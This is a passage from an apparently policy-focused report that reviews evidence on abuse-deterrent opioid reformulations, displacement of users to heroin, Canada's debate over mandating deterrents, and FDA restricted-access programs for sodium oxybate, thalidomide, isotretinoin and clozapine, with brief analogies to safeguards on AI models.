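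However, the bar closed off only one source. US retail pharmacies filled about 50 million oxycodone prescriptions in 2017, and only about 7 percent were for extended-release products such as OxyContin. The rest were for immediate-release products, and none of those on the market that year had a deterrent label. The FDA also did not bar every crushable original. In June 2013, it found that the maker of Opana ER had withdrawn its original tablets for reasons other than safety, as stated in its *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013).

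An AI developer can likewise retire an older model with weaker safeguards, but it cannot retire a competitor's model or open-weight copies.

### Zohydro ER, approved without a deterrent

Later in 2013, the FDA approved Zohydro ER, an extended-release form of the opioid hydrocodone, with no abuse-deterrent design. The decision was controversial. The obvious objection is that the agency had just barred copies of another crushable, long-acting opioid because of its potential for abuse.

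The relative test probably explains the difference. The FDA barred the original OxyContin when a safer version of the same drug offered the same benefits. No such version of extended-release hydrocodone existed in 2013, and the FDA approved the first, Hysingla ER, in November 2014. The two decisions are consistent under this test, but the test has a weakness, because the FDA may not require a deterrent in the first product of its kind.

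The National Academies also criticized the evidence for Zohydro's benefits. The main trial compared the drug with a placebo, so it could not show whether the drug was better than existing treatments. All the patients had lower back pain, although doctors might also prescribe the drug for cancer or arthritis. Patients who took Zohydro did slightly better on a pain scale, but it was unclear whether they would notice the difference, and pain worsened overall in both groups. The National Academies argued that the FDA should stop judging opioids much like any other drug and give more weight to the harm they can do to the wider public.

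### Who bears the cost?

According to Nadel, patients who take their tablets as directed gain nothing from a deterrent, and the benefits to society were still "theoretical" and unsupported by data in 2018. Some patients are worse off because the new OxyContin can swell and turn to gel in the digestive tract even when swallowed normally. People who used to crush the original into food or a feeding tube also had to find another drug.

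The ban on copies of the original kept out cheaper competitors. Other companies could in some cases still seek approval by a different, more expensive route, according to RAPS's *Purdue's NDA for OxyContin Formally Withdrawn* (2013). As of late 2018, no generic opioid had an FDA-approved deterrent label.

Deterrent opioids also gained little of the market. Prescriptions for them fell from about 4.9 million in 2013 to 3.8 million in 2017, and nearly 88 percent of the 2017 total was for OxyContin. By late 2018, four of the ten products with deterrent labels had been discontinued or withdrawn. Price may have contributed, but doctors were also prescribing fewer opioids of all kinds.

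Doctors may also take "abuse-deterrent" to mean "less addictive" and prescribe such tablets more freely. But the new OxyContin contains the same opioid as the old one, and a patient can become addicted without ever crushing a tablet. The advisers who voted on the new tablet in 2009 had good reason to worry about how Purdue would describe it. According to the National Academies, Purdue's promotion of the original had driven sales from $48 million to more than $1 billion, and opioid manufacturers had played down the risk of addiction in their advertising.

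## Did abuse-deterrent opioids reduce harm?

After Purdue changed the tablet, people snorted and injected OxyContin less, but nobody has shown that the change reduced overdoses. The FDA asked outside advisers to review the evidence in September 2020, ten years after it approved the new version. Researchers still disagree about how many of the OxyContin users who switched to heroin would have done so without the change.

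OxyContin is the best case to study because it was the first abuse-deterrent opioid to reach a large market. Purdue also stopped shipping the old tablets as soon as it launched the new ones, so researchers can clearly compare outcomes before and after the switch.

### The four required studies

The FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020), the agenda for the two-day meeting, lists four studies that the FDA had required. All four were observational, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021), an article in a consumer newsletter. Researchers did not assign anyone to a drug. They compared trends in OxyContin abuse with trends for other opioids, from two years before the change to as much as five years after it. The Hospitalist (2020) gives the size of each study and its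 main result:

| Study | Population | Comparison drugs | Result for OxyContin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction assessments (NAVIPPRO) | 66,897 assessments of people under evaluation for substance use or entering treatment | Opioids without a deterrent, including extended-release morphine and immediate-release hydrocodone | Snorting and injecting fell by up to 52 percent relative to the comparison drugs |
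| Poison centers | 308,465 calls about people who took opioids intentionally | Opioids without a deterrent | Calls fell by up to 28 percent immediately after the change |
| Treatment programs | 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other programs | Opioids without a deterrent | Abuse fell by up to 27 percent relative to the comparison drugs |
| Insurance claims | 297,836 patients who received OxyContin and 659,673 who received a comparison drug | Morphine, fentanyl patches and methadone, among others | No evidence of a change in fatal or nonfatal overdoses |

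The FDA's reviewers called the evidence on snorting and injecting "fairly compelling", though mainly for people with advanced addictions. They found the other evidence much less convincing, according to Wolfe (2020), *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, testimony for the advocacy group Public Citizen. They did not find compelling evidence in the addiction assessments that overall abuse of OxyContin had fallen. They thought the drop in poison-center calls might have come from wider trends in opioid use, and they found the results from treatment programs mixed.

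Purdue argued that overdoses fell among patients who were prescribed OxyContin and no other opioid. FDA staff accepted this but replied that few patients used OxyContin alone, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020). The insurance study also followed people who had received a prescription, so it probably missed many overdoses among friends and relatives who took their tablets, whom the deterrent was supposed to protect too.

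Comparing OxyContin with other opioids can overstate the new tablet's benefit if people switch to those opioids. Suppose 100 people snort OxyContin and 100 snort morphine, and 30 of the OxyContin users then switch to morphine. That leaves 70 OxyContin users and 130 morphine users. OxyContin abuse has fallen by 46 percent relative to morphine abuse (1 − 0.70 ÷ 1.30), but 200 people are still snorting opioids.

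### The three votes

The committee voted on whether the new tablet had meaningfully reduced three outcomes, compared with the old one. The counts below come from Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, and from The Hospitalist's report:

| Did the new tablet meaningfully reduce ... | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| abuse of OxyContin by snorting, injecting or another non-oral route? | 20 | 7 | 1 |
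| overall abuse of OxyContin? | 2 | 26 | 0 |
| the risk of opioid overdose? | 1 | 26 | 1 |

Most of the 20 members who voted yes on the question about snorting and injecting relied on the addiction assessments, but few thought the evidence was better than moderate. Hernandez-Diaz, the epidemiologist who chaired the meeting, noted that part of the decline could reflect the general fall in opioid use. Zibbell, a public health researcher who voted no, was disappointed that there was not more data and said many researchers could have studied the change in the years available. The members never agreed on how large a reduction had to be to count as meaningful.

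A "no" on overdoses meant that the studies had failed to show a benefit, not that they had ruled one out. Many other things changed around 2010. Authorities were closing "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions to almost anyone, and more treatment centers were opening. Doctors may have given the new tablet mainly to patients they considered risky, and some patients may have asked for a different drug. Opioid prescriptions peaked at 260 million in 2012 and fell by 41 percent over the next seven years. Overdoses also often involve several drugs, which makes it hard to link a death to one brand of tablet. Nelson, another member, called the quality of the evidence "fairly poor", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn't curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say*.

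### Why less snorting need not mean fewer overdoses

People who can no longer snort a tablet can still swallow it, and swallowing was already the most common way to abuse OxyContin. Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) write in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* that the evidence before the committee showed a significant rise in swallowing after the reformulation. If most people who stop snorting swallow more tablets instead, the number of people abusing the drug hardly falls.

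Other users defeated the protection. In 2015, Cicero and Ellis reported on 88 people who had misused OxyContin both before and after its abuse-deterrent reformulation. Forty-three percent had moved from snorting or injecting to swallowing, and 34 percent had found a way to keep snorting or injecting. The remaining 23 percent had only ever swallowed it, so the new design did not affect them.

Some people switched entirely from OxyContin to another opioid. That counts as a success in a study of OxyContin abuse, but it reduces overdoses only if the other drug is safer or the person takes less of it. People had many other opioids to choose from, since those with deterrents made up only about 2 percent of US opioid prescriptions in 2019. A deterrent can also lead people to take a drug in a more dangerous way, as seems to have happened with Opana ER, which some users began to inject instead of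 snort.

### Evidence that users moved to heroin

Heroin deaths in the United States grew fivefold between 2010 and 2018, to almost 15,000 a year. The rise began at about the time the abuse-deterrent version of OxyContin appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that the new version caused the rise. Three groups of researchers have tried to establish a causal link in different ways.

From 2009 to 2012, Cicero, Ellis and Surratt surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment whose main drug was a prescription opioid. The share who named OxyContin as that drug fell from 35.6 percent before the abuse-deterrent version replaced the original to 12.8 percent 21 months afterward. Over the same period, the share who had recently used heroin nearly doubled. In interviews with patients who had tried both versions, 24 percent said they had found a way around the deterrent, and two-thirds said they had switched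 to another opioid, most often heroin.

These answers are the most direct evidence of cause, because the users explained their own reasons. But the survey covered only people who entered treatment. It would therefore have missed the deterrent's greatest successes, the people who gave up opioids because the new tablets were unpleasant to snort.

The economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula looked for the new tablet's effect in death records. Purdue had replaced the old tablet in every state at once, so there was no unaffected state for comparison. But OxyContin misuse had been far more common in some states than in others. If the new tablet pushed users to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest.

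Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, explain this method and apply it to crime. In simplified form, the model is:

deaths in a state in a given year = the state's usual level + the national change that year + (effect that year × the state's earlier misuse rate) + other known factors

The state's usual level accounts for lasting differences between states, such as a long-established heroin market. The national change accounts for anything that affected all states equally, such as a fall in the price of heroin. The remainder is the extra change in states where more people had misused OxyContin. This extra change should be close to zero before 2010 and grow afterward. If it was already growing before 2010, something else was probably driving the deaths.

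Alpert and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose faster after 2010 in states where misuse had been more common. They estimated that the new tablet could explain as much as 80 percent of the subsequent threefold rise in heroin deaths. They found much less evidence that total overdose deaths had fallen in those states. The 80 percent estimate assumes that nothing else affected the high-misuse states especially strongly at the same time, but pill-mill laws and prescription monitoring could have done so. The economists adjusted for several such policies, but a yes-or-no variable for a law doesn't measure how strictly a state enforced it.

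*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) used statistical tests that search monthly figures for the point where a trend changes. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue switched to the abuse-deterrent tablet, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths grew more in places where people already had more access to heroin and prescription opioids, as one would expect if users were switching from one to the other. The paper concluded that a heroin death replaced each prescription-opioid death the new tablet prevented, so the combined death rate did not fall.

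If that estimate is right, the deterrent worked as its designers intended but saved no lives during the study period. The longer-term results may have been worse. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues, 2022) cites a later analysis in which overdoses rose sharply in the areas most exposed to the change.

### Other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths

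Some of the move to heroin began before Purdue changed its tablet in 2010. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues cite several studies that found people switching from pills to heroin before then, and others that found a growing number of people since 2005 had started with heroin without using pills first. The price of a pure gram of heroin also fell, from about $1,237 in 1992 to $465 in 2012, and it had stayed below $600 since 2001. The new tablet could still have sped up the move to heroin.

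Research published by FDA staff in 2020 found no evidence that the new tablet had increased heroin use or heroin addiction. Lundstrom and colleagues point to national survey data in which people who had misused OxyContin before the change had 58 percent lower odds of starting heroin than people who had misused other prescription opioids. This counts against the theory that OxyContin users were the main source of new heroin users, although it doesn't show what those users did after the tablet changed.

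Lundstrom and colleagues also tested a rival explanation in West Virginia, which had the country's highest opioid prescribing rate from 2006 to 2011. They suspected that a general shortage of pills mattered more than the earlier change to one brand. Most of the opioid tablets shipped to the state were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone.

The researchers examined 9,419 opioid deaths from 2005 to 2020 and calculated, for each quarter, the share involving prescription opioids and the share involving heroin or illicit fentanyl. They then fitted lines that could bend at one of three dates: the launch of the new OxyContin in the third quarter of 2010, the peak in the number of opioid tablets shipped to the state in the third quarter of 2011, or the peak in the total strength of those shipments in the fourth quarter of 2012. Total strength counts a strong tablet as more than a weak one. They allowed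 three or six months for each event to affect deaths.

Lundstrom and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with complexity, so lower is better. By convention, a gap of more than 2 points matters. With a six-month delay, the model using the 2011 date scored lower than the one using the launch of the new OxyContin, by 3.1 points for prescription opioids and 3.8 points for illicit ones. They conclude that falling supplies may have had the larger effect.

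The result is weaker than it looks. When the researchers measured supply by strength instead of by number of tablets, the launch of the new OxyContin fitted the deaths better than the peak in shipments, by 7.2 points for prescription opioids and 4.9 for illicit ones. The two leading dates are also only a year apart, so a delayed effect of the new tablet could easily look like an event in 2011. Pharmacies may have had old tablets in stock after August 2010, and some users probably tried other pills before heroin. Lundstrom and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish cause and that a rural state may not represent the country.

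Zhang and Guth's account, as summarized by Lundstrom and colleagues, may best reconcile the evidence. They found that most OxyContin users switched to generic oxycodone after the reformulation. Deaths from illicit opioids began to rise nearly two years later, and heroin deaths were highest in states where people had used a lot of generic oxycodone. On this account, the new tablet led people to switch mostly to other pills, and many turned to heroin only when those pills became scarce too.

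Interviews with users fit this account fairly well. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues interviewed 148 people in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin who used heroin or fentanyl, or used prescription opioids nonmedically. Of the 134 who had started with prescription opioids, 111 had moved on to heroin or fentanyl, most of them after 2010. They said they needed larger doses as their tolerance grew, while doctors became less willing to prescribe and street pills became scarcer and more expensive. In rural Kentucky, fewer than half had switched.

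The researchers found their first participants through treatment centers and services for drug users, and those participants referred others, so the sample leaned heavily toward people with serious problems. The figure of 111 out of 134 therefore doesn't mean that 83 percent of all people who misuse pills go on to heroin. Many participants were also recalling events from a decade earlier. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, which had more to do with the supply of pills in general than with any one tablet.

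The committee came to a similar view in 2020. Its members agreed that the change had probably led people to replace OxyContin with heroin and other opioids, but that this would be difficult to prove while so much else was happening. The dispute is mostly about how many people went to heroin, how directly, and how much of this the new tablet caused. Few critics claim that former OxyContin users stopped taking opioids.

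### Effects on crime and children

Zhao and Sun looked for harm beyond overdoses. They studied arrests, property crime, child maltreatment and food pantry use from 2001 to 2019, using the comparison of states that Alpert and colleagues developed.

They report that arrests for drug violations rose more after 2010 in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher. For each additional percentage point of misuse, there were about 116 more arrests per 100,000 people in 2012 and 144 more in 2015, or 24 to 30 percent of the earlier average. The average misuse rate was only 0.57 percent, so a percentage point is a large difference and the effect in a typical state would be smaller.

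The evidence for this effect is weak. In Zhao and Sun's preferred model, the increases from 2012 to 2015 are significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent, and the later increases are not significant even at that level. When they analyzed drug possession and sale arrests combined, a measure that covers almost the same arrests, the effect disappeared once they accounted for trends that had begun before 2010. Arrests also depend on how actively police enforce drug laws, and the category includes marijuana.

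Car theft also rose more in states with higher earlier misuse, but the increase was not statistically significant at the 10 percent level until 2016. By then illicit fentanyl had spread, and many things other than the tablet introduced in 2010 could have affected theft. Zhao and Sun found no significant effect on burglary after accounting for earlier trends, and none on child maltreatment or food pantry use. They suggest that the last two measures may be too broad, since the data don't single out families affected by drugs. The study adds a little evidence that the harm moved elsewhere, but much less than the studies of deaths do.

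### When does a deterrent reduce total harm?

A deterrent that works on its own product reduces total harm only if the people it puts off end up safer. Suppose that a share s of them switch to another drug, that this drug is r times as dangerous as the original, and that the rest come to no further harm. Total harm among these people then changes by:

change in harm = (s × r) − 1

If half of the people deterred from misusing a reformulated pill switch to something equally dangerous, harm among them falls by 50 percent. If two-thirds switch, as in the interviews by Cicero and colleagues, a substitute one and a half times as dangerous cancels the whole benefit. Heroin of unknown strength was probably more dangerous than that, especially once dealers began mixing it with fentanyl, but generic oxycodone probably was not. The net effect on harm therefore depends heavily on whether people switched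 to heroin or to other pills.

This calculation leaves out people who never started. A teenager who finds a tablet in the medicine cabinet may get a much stronger effect if it can be crushed, and a deterrent could stop that first experience from leading to others. Such benefits might take years to appear, and studies of people already in treatment can't detect them. But the record of state prescription monitoring programs is a reason for caution. Some researchers predicted that these programs would increase heroin use at first and then reduce opioid use, because fewer people would start on pills. Dickson-Gomez and colleagues note that overdose deaths instead kept rising and passed 100,000 in 2021.

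The timing of the deterrent probably made displacement worse. The number of people who said they had used OxyContin nonmedically grew from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003, according to FDA figures cited by Brillient. By the time Purdue changed the tablet in 2010, many users were already dependent and had strong reasons to look for a replacement. If the tablet had been hard to crush from the start, there would have been fewer such users. The studies cover a drug that gained protection after 15 years of sales, so they may overstate the displacement that would follow if a drug were protected from launch.

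Deterrents can also do harm if they lead doctors to prescribe opioids too freely. The FDA's briefing for the 2020 meeting included a survey of 320 doctors, dentists and other professionals who regularly prescribed opioids. Nearly half wrongly believed that abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive or had been proven to reduce abuse by swallowing. Only a third knew that these drugs were as addictive as other opioids. Some committee members wanted to replace the term "abuse deterrent" with "crush resistant", which describes the tablet without implying anything about how it affects the person who takes it.

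The evidence suggests that Purdue's new tablet reduced snorting and injecting of OxyContin, but it doesn't show that the tablet made the public safer. The FDA's reviewers concluded much the same, saying it was unclear whether the change had reduced overdoses or had "a net public health benefit". Measuring whether a safeguard reduces harm requires counting the harm from substitutes as well as from the protected product. The same is true for an AI model whose refusals may send an attacker to another model.

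### Canada's debate over mandatory deterrents

If people switch from a protected product to an unprotected one, the government could require the protection in every product. Canada considered this between 2013 and 2017. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the parliamentary debates and hearings.

Purdue's Canadian company replaced OxyContin with a crush-resistant version, OxyNEO, in February 2012, two years after the switch in the United States and the same year OxyContin's patent expired. Canada did not bar crushable copies, although the FDA later did, and six manufacturers began making them. Patients and drug users could therefore still get legally made crushable pills, often at a lower price.

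The health committee of Canada's House of Commons heard from nine witnesses who supported abuse-deterrent opioids, five who were skeptical and four with mixed views. It recommended only that Health Canada, the national drug regulator, consider the merits of these drugs. A Senate committee went further in 2014 and recommended that every prescription opioid that could be abused have a deterrent as a condition of approval.

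Supporters wanted a mandate for different reasons. Landau, Purdue's chief executive, told the legislators that the original drug's "Achilles heel" was that it was easy to crush. A pharmacists' representative argued that stocking crushable tablets exposed pharmacies to robbery, and the head of the Assembly of First Nations warned that generic oxycodone would hurt communities already struggling with addiction. Most of them wanted the generic tablets off the market. Purdue stood to gain from that, as it did when the FDA barred copies of the original OxyContin.

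One opponent, Persaud, a professor of medicine, told senators that Purdue had already made false claims about the low abuse potential of one product and now seemed to be repeating them about another. Purdue's brochures called OxyNEO "far safer" but said in small print that the clinical significance of the results was not yet established. Generic manufacturers argued that they sold their tablets cheaply and did not promote them to doctors, and that a mandate would give Purdue a reason to start promoting again. One legislator asked whether people could get around the protection with a microwave oven or would just switch drugs. Other opponents thought that ordinary tablets were a safer supply than street drugs for people who were already addicted.

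Health Canada's officials were among the most effective opponents. They said the law required them to judge a drug by its risks to its intended patients, and that they knew of no diversion of the generic tablets. One official said American regulators had more freedom to consider evidence about other people. The Canadian regulator therefore had no clear authority to weigh the harm the deterrent was supposed to prevent.

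Health Canada proposed a mandate for abuse-deterrent tablets in 2015, but a new Liberal government abandoned it in 2016. A bill from a Conservative member of parliament, C-307, failed the following year. Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues studied the arguments and did not measure what a mandate would have done, but they note that most Canadian opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting tablets. A mandate would have removed the crushable generics that people could switch to, but they could still have swallowed the protected tablets or bought heroin.

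## Which restricted-access drug programs worked?

The FDA's strictest REMS programs rely on enrollment and required checks instead of tamper-resistant tablets. Sodium oxybate and thalidomide have good safety records under such programs, and isotretinoin has a mixed one. Most of the programs had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions contributed to the good results.

### Sodium oxybate

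Sodium oxybate, sold as Xyrem, treats narcolepsy, a disorder that causes extreme daytime sleepiness and sudden loss of muscle control. It is the sodium salt of gamma-hydroxybutyrate (GHB), a well-known drug of abuse. Sharp (2017) notes in the FDA memo *Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS* that the drug quickly causes sedation and amnesia, which endangers both people who take it by choice and people drugged by attackers. Abuse can lead to coma and death.

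The FDA approved Xyrem (sodium oxybate) in 2002 on condition that the manufacturer restrict its distribution. *The Xyrem (Sodium Oxybate) Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Program* (Strunc, Black and colleagues, 2021) describes how the restrictions work. A doctor first has to study the risks and agree to the rules. The doctor and patient then sign an enrollment form together. One pharmacy serves the whole country. Before it fills a prescription, it checks that the doctor is certified and that the patient is enrolled and has no other active prescription for the drug. A pharmacist counsels each new patient. The pharmacy then ships the patient at most a 90-day supply and tracks the package, and an adult signs for it.

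The pharmacy also keeps a history of each patient. When someone asks for an early refill or reports a lost, stolen or spilled bottle, a pharmacist has to write a report. For an early refill, the pharmacist also reviews the patient's earlier reports and notifies the doctor. One spilled bottle means little, but several in a year might suggest that the patient is taking too much of the drug or selling some of it.

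Strunc and colleagues give the program's results for the year ending in December 2017:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Patients who received the drug | 17,037 |
| Shipments | 146,426 |
| Shipments with bottles lost and never recovered | 13 |
| Notices to doctors about suspected misuse | 343 |
| Notices to doctors about suspected abuse | 31 |
| Notices to doctors about suspected diversion | 22 |

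That is about one suspected diversion for every 770 patients. The pharmacy sent nothing to patients it had removed from the program, and no patient had overlapping prescriptions.

These figures are convincing about the supply chain, because a pharmacy can count its packages. They are much less informative about patients' homes, because a patient who gives a friend a few doses and never asks for an early refill leaves no trace in the records. The records also can't be used to count the people who wanted GHB and bought it illegally instead. An earlier review, *Safety overview of postmarketing and clinical experience* (2009), found only 5 reported diversions in about 600,000 bottles, but it may have included only known incidents, whereas Strunc and colleagues also counted suspected ones. Several of Strunc's co-authors worked for the manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals.

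Unlike OxyContin's deterrent, the restrictions applied from the first day of sale, so they did not displace a large group of existing users.

### An injection that patients never hold

Extended-release buprenorphine, which Indivior sells as Sublocade, treats opioid addiction. A health worker injects it under the patient's skin, usually once a month, and it forms a solid lump that slowly releases the drug. Indivior warns that if someone injected it into a vein, the lump could block a blood vessel or travel to the lungs and kill them. This risk is serious because many people with an opioid addiction have injected drugs.

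Only certified clinics and pharmacies may order Sublocade. The FDA required the program to make sure that nobody distributed it directly to patients, according to HCPLive's *Injectable Buprenorphine Sublocade Gets FDA Nod, Black Box Warning*. Patients therefore have no doses to share with friends or relatives. A patient could still try to remove the lump that the injection forms under the skin, so Indivior's *Prescribing Information* tells health workers to examine the injection site for signs of tampering.

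The main reason to think this program worked is its design, since there are few public figures on diverted or wrongly injected doses. The design is practical only for a drug that patients need about once a month. People with narcolepsy, for example, take sodium oxybate twice a night, so they have to keep it at home.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide, now mainly a cancer drug, causes severe birth defects. Patients rarely want to misuse it, so its restricted-access program has to guard against accidents, ignorance and failed contraception. Its manufacturer, Celgene, drew partly on experience with isotretinoin and clozapine when it designed the controls, according to *S.T.E.P.S*, an article named after the program. Celgene controlled access to the drug, trained doctors, pharmacists and patients, and monitored whether they followed the rules. For thalidomide and two related drugs, the FDA requires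 a woman who could become pregnant to take two pregnancy tests before treatment, one a week for the first month, and then one every two to four weeks (Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues).

Boston University's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* reports no pregnancies among the 26,655 patients surveyed while the survey was a mandatory part of the program. But only 6 percent of these patients, or about 1,600, were women who could become pregnant. If the true rate had been one pregnancy per 1,000 such women, the expected number would have been 1.6, and the chance of finding none would have been about 20 percent (e^−1.6). The result is good, but it doesn't rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

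Other records show that the program was imperfect. *Thalidomide use in the US* reports that 72 patients had positive pregnancy tests, 69 of which were false alarms. Two of the other three women learned that they were pregnant before they received the drug. The third tested negative, started treatment and then tested positive. She stopped taking thalidomide and later miscarried. Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid* reports two pregnancies among partners of thalidomide users in the first year of sales. Both women conceived more than a month after their partners stopped treatment, when the program no longer required contraception.

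### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, treats severe acne very effectively. It also causes severe birth defects, and many of the people who need it are young women. The FDA and the manufacturers tightened the rules several times after 1984 because women kept becoming pregnant while taking it. In 2006 they launched iPLEDGE, which enrolls every patient, prescriber, pharmacy and wholesaler in one computer system.

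The manufacturers describe the original process in IPMG's *Briefing Document iPLEDGE* (2023), which they wrote for a meeting of FDA advisers. A patient who could become pregnant had to:

1. test negative and enroll,
2. use two forms of contraception, or abstain from sex, for 30 days,
3. test negative again during the first five days of her menstrual cycle,
4. answer questions about the risks and confirm her contraception, and
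5. collect the drug within seven days of the second test, after the pharmacist had obtained authorization from the system.

She received no more than 30 days' supply, and she had to take another test and answer the questions again before each refill.

In ten months of 2021, the program recorded 184 pregnancies in which the fetus was or may have been exposed to the drug, about one for every 1,000 patients who could become pregnant and were authorized to take it. In its first 16 years, the program also found at least 516 pregnancies before the patient took a first dose.

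Canada provides a rough comparison. Its program calls for similar tests and contraception, but no system checks whether anyone complies. Researchers followed 59,271 female patients and estimated that 16 to 24 per 1,000 became pregnant during treatment. Enforcement probably explains some of the large difference between the two countries. But the Canadian researchers looked for pregnancies among everyone who filled a prescription, while iPLEDGE depends on someone reporting the pregnancy, so the American figure is more likely to be an undercount. The Canadian data also come from 1996 to 2011, when habits and contraceptive methods may have been different.

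iPLEDGE compares less favorably with its predecessor. Researchers who searched the FDA's database of side effects found 6,740 pregnancies among isotretinoin users from 1997 to 2017 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). They concluded that iPLEDGE had not reduced the rate of fetal exposure more than the earlier program had. Yearly reports fell from a peak of 768 in 2006 to between 218 and 310 after 2011, according to the Harvard Gazette. But doctors, patients and companies submit these reports, and iPLEDGE's launch may have prompted more of them in 2006, so neither the peak nor the later decline is a reliable measure of how many pregnancies occurred.

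### Where isotretinoin's program fell short

The main weakness of iPLEDGE is that a pregnancy test can't show whether a patient will become pregnant next month. Over ten months, the program caught 33 pregnancies before treatment began but recorded 184 that were exposed or possibly exposed to the drug. Monthly tests limit how long an exposure lasts, and the median was 16.5 days among the 124 pregnancies with known dates. But even a short exposure can cause severe birth defects.

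Patients can also falsify test results. The FDA allowed home pregnancy tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the manufacturers wanted to end home testing after the emergency, citing research that found deliberate falsification "at an unacceptable rate". The FDA disagreed. Its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* explains that since November 2023 patients have had to take pre-treatment tests in a medical setting, but doctors may accept home tests afterward. Doctors who do so are responsible for reducing the risk of falsified results.

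The FDA also removed a 19-day wait for patients who missed their first seven-day window to collect isotretinoin. The manufacturers had defended the wait because it had revealed 12 pregnancies in about five years, and an immediate second test might have missed some of them. The FDA judged that the drug's benefits would still outweigh its risks if patients faced fewer burdens. It formally approved the changes in February 2026.

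Dependence on a single computer system caused another failure. In December 2021 the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new platform after the company running the old one withdrew. Many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in, and patients missed treatment. The FDA proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers said they could not introduce either quickly. A month later, some users still could not get into their accounts.

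### Clozapine and the cost of control

A locked account delays treatment for a patient with acne, but it can be far more dangerous for a patient with severe schizophrenia. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs, and it can reduce suicidal behavior. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a sometimes fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection.

Clozapine's program required doctors, pharmacies and patients to enroll. Patients had blood tests every week at first, then every two weeks and eventually every month (Brown, 2025, *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia*). The results went into a database, and the pharmacist had to check them before supplying the drug. A healthy patient could therefore go without clozapine if someone missed an appointment or failed to enter a result. According to Psychiatric News (2025), the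 program sometimes caused life-threatening interruptions in treatment.

The FDA ended the clozapine program on June 13, 2025, after reviewing two decades of data and consulting outside advisers. The advisers agreed that patients still needed blood tests but thought doctors no longer needed to document them through the program. The FDA (2025) found that doctors understood the risk of neutropenia better than they had in 1989, when it approved clozapine. It concluded that warnings on the label were enough and that ending the program would improve access. The risk remains, and the FDA still recommends the same monitoring.

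In its explanation, the FDA doesn't estimate how many patients had lost treatment or how many might now skip their blood tests, so the trade-off is hard to check. But the decision is easier to defend for clozapine than it would be for sodium oxybate. Clozapine patients and their doctors both want to catch neutropenia early, so they have good reason to continue the tests without a pharmacist enforcing them. Someone who wants to sell sodium oxybate has good reason to stop cooperating once the checks end.

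### What the better programs share

The programs with better records have few gatekeepers, a check that someone must pass before each supply of the drug, an outcome that can be counted, and the power to cut off a participant. Nobody has tested these features separately, so their importance is inferred from how the programs work. Comparing programs of different strictness could help, but their patients also differ. *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* (2023) identified 11 programs meant to prevent birth defects, two of which used recommendations instead of requirements. The drugs treat conditions as different as acne and cancer, so pregnancy rates would differ even under the same rules.

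A program with few gatekeepers can still have more than one. In 2009 Jazz proposed letting several pharmacies dispense sodium oxybate, which it said would "increase patient access without compromising patient safety". It dropped the idea in early 2011, after a competitor had applied to sell a generic version and Jazz had listed patents on its distribution system. The FDA thought any pharmacy that met the requirements could dispense the drug safely, and it worried that a single pharmacy made access harder. It still approved Jazz's single-pharmacy program in 2015 to end a long dispute.

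In January 2017 the FDA allowed generic manufacturers to use several pharmacies. An electronic system, similar to one in the program for fast-acting fentanyl products, checks the enrollments and rejects a prescription if any is missing. The pharmacy also has to ask Jazz's pharmacy whether the patient has an overlapping prescription and whether Jazz's program has removed the patient or doctor for suspected abuse. Sharp expected this arrangement to be equally safe. Its most important feature is probably that every pharmacy can check the same history. In 2024 the FDA strengthened this check for a newer oxybate drug, Lumryz, by requiring its pharmacies to ask all the other oxybate programs when they last supplied the patient.

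A check is most reliable when gatekeepers can use their own records. Sodium oxybate's pharmacy can look up what it shipped last month, but iPLEDGE has to rely on what patients report about contraception. A developer that gives vetted users a less restricted AI model may likewise have to rely on what those users say about their plans.

Counting outcomes helps only if someone outside the program can examine the results. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in 2019 that, after 13 years of iPLEDGE, the FDA had not published the registry's data or said whether the program worked. In 2023 the FDA told the manufacturers to stop recording each pregnancy's outcome in the registry. That reduces paperwork, but it will make it harder to learn how much harm the drug causes in the pregnancies still exposed to it.

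The power to remove patients may work mainly as a threat. In the year that Strunc and colleagues studied, the sodium oxybate program removed 1,248 patients but listed none as removed for breaking the rules. It removed 1,198 of them because their doctor had left the program, usually after moving or retiring. Those patients had to enroll again through a certified doctor to continue treatment. The program also approved 973 of 1,155 requests for early refills. The threat of removal may have kept patients honest, or the pharmacy and doctors may have been reluctant to refuse a patient who needed the drug. Without a comparison group, the low rate of suspected diversion fits either explanation.

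## Why did the fentanyl and opioid programs fail?

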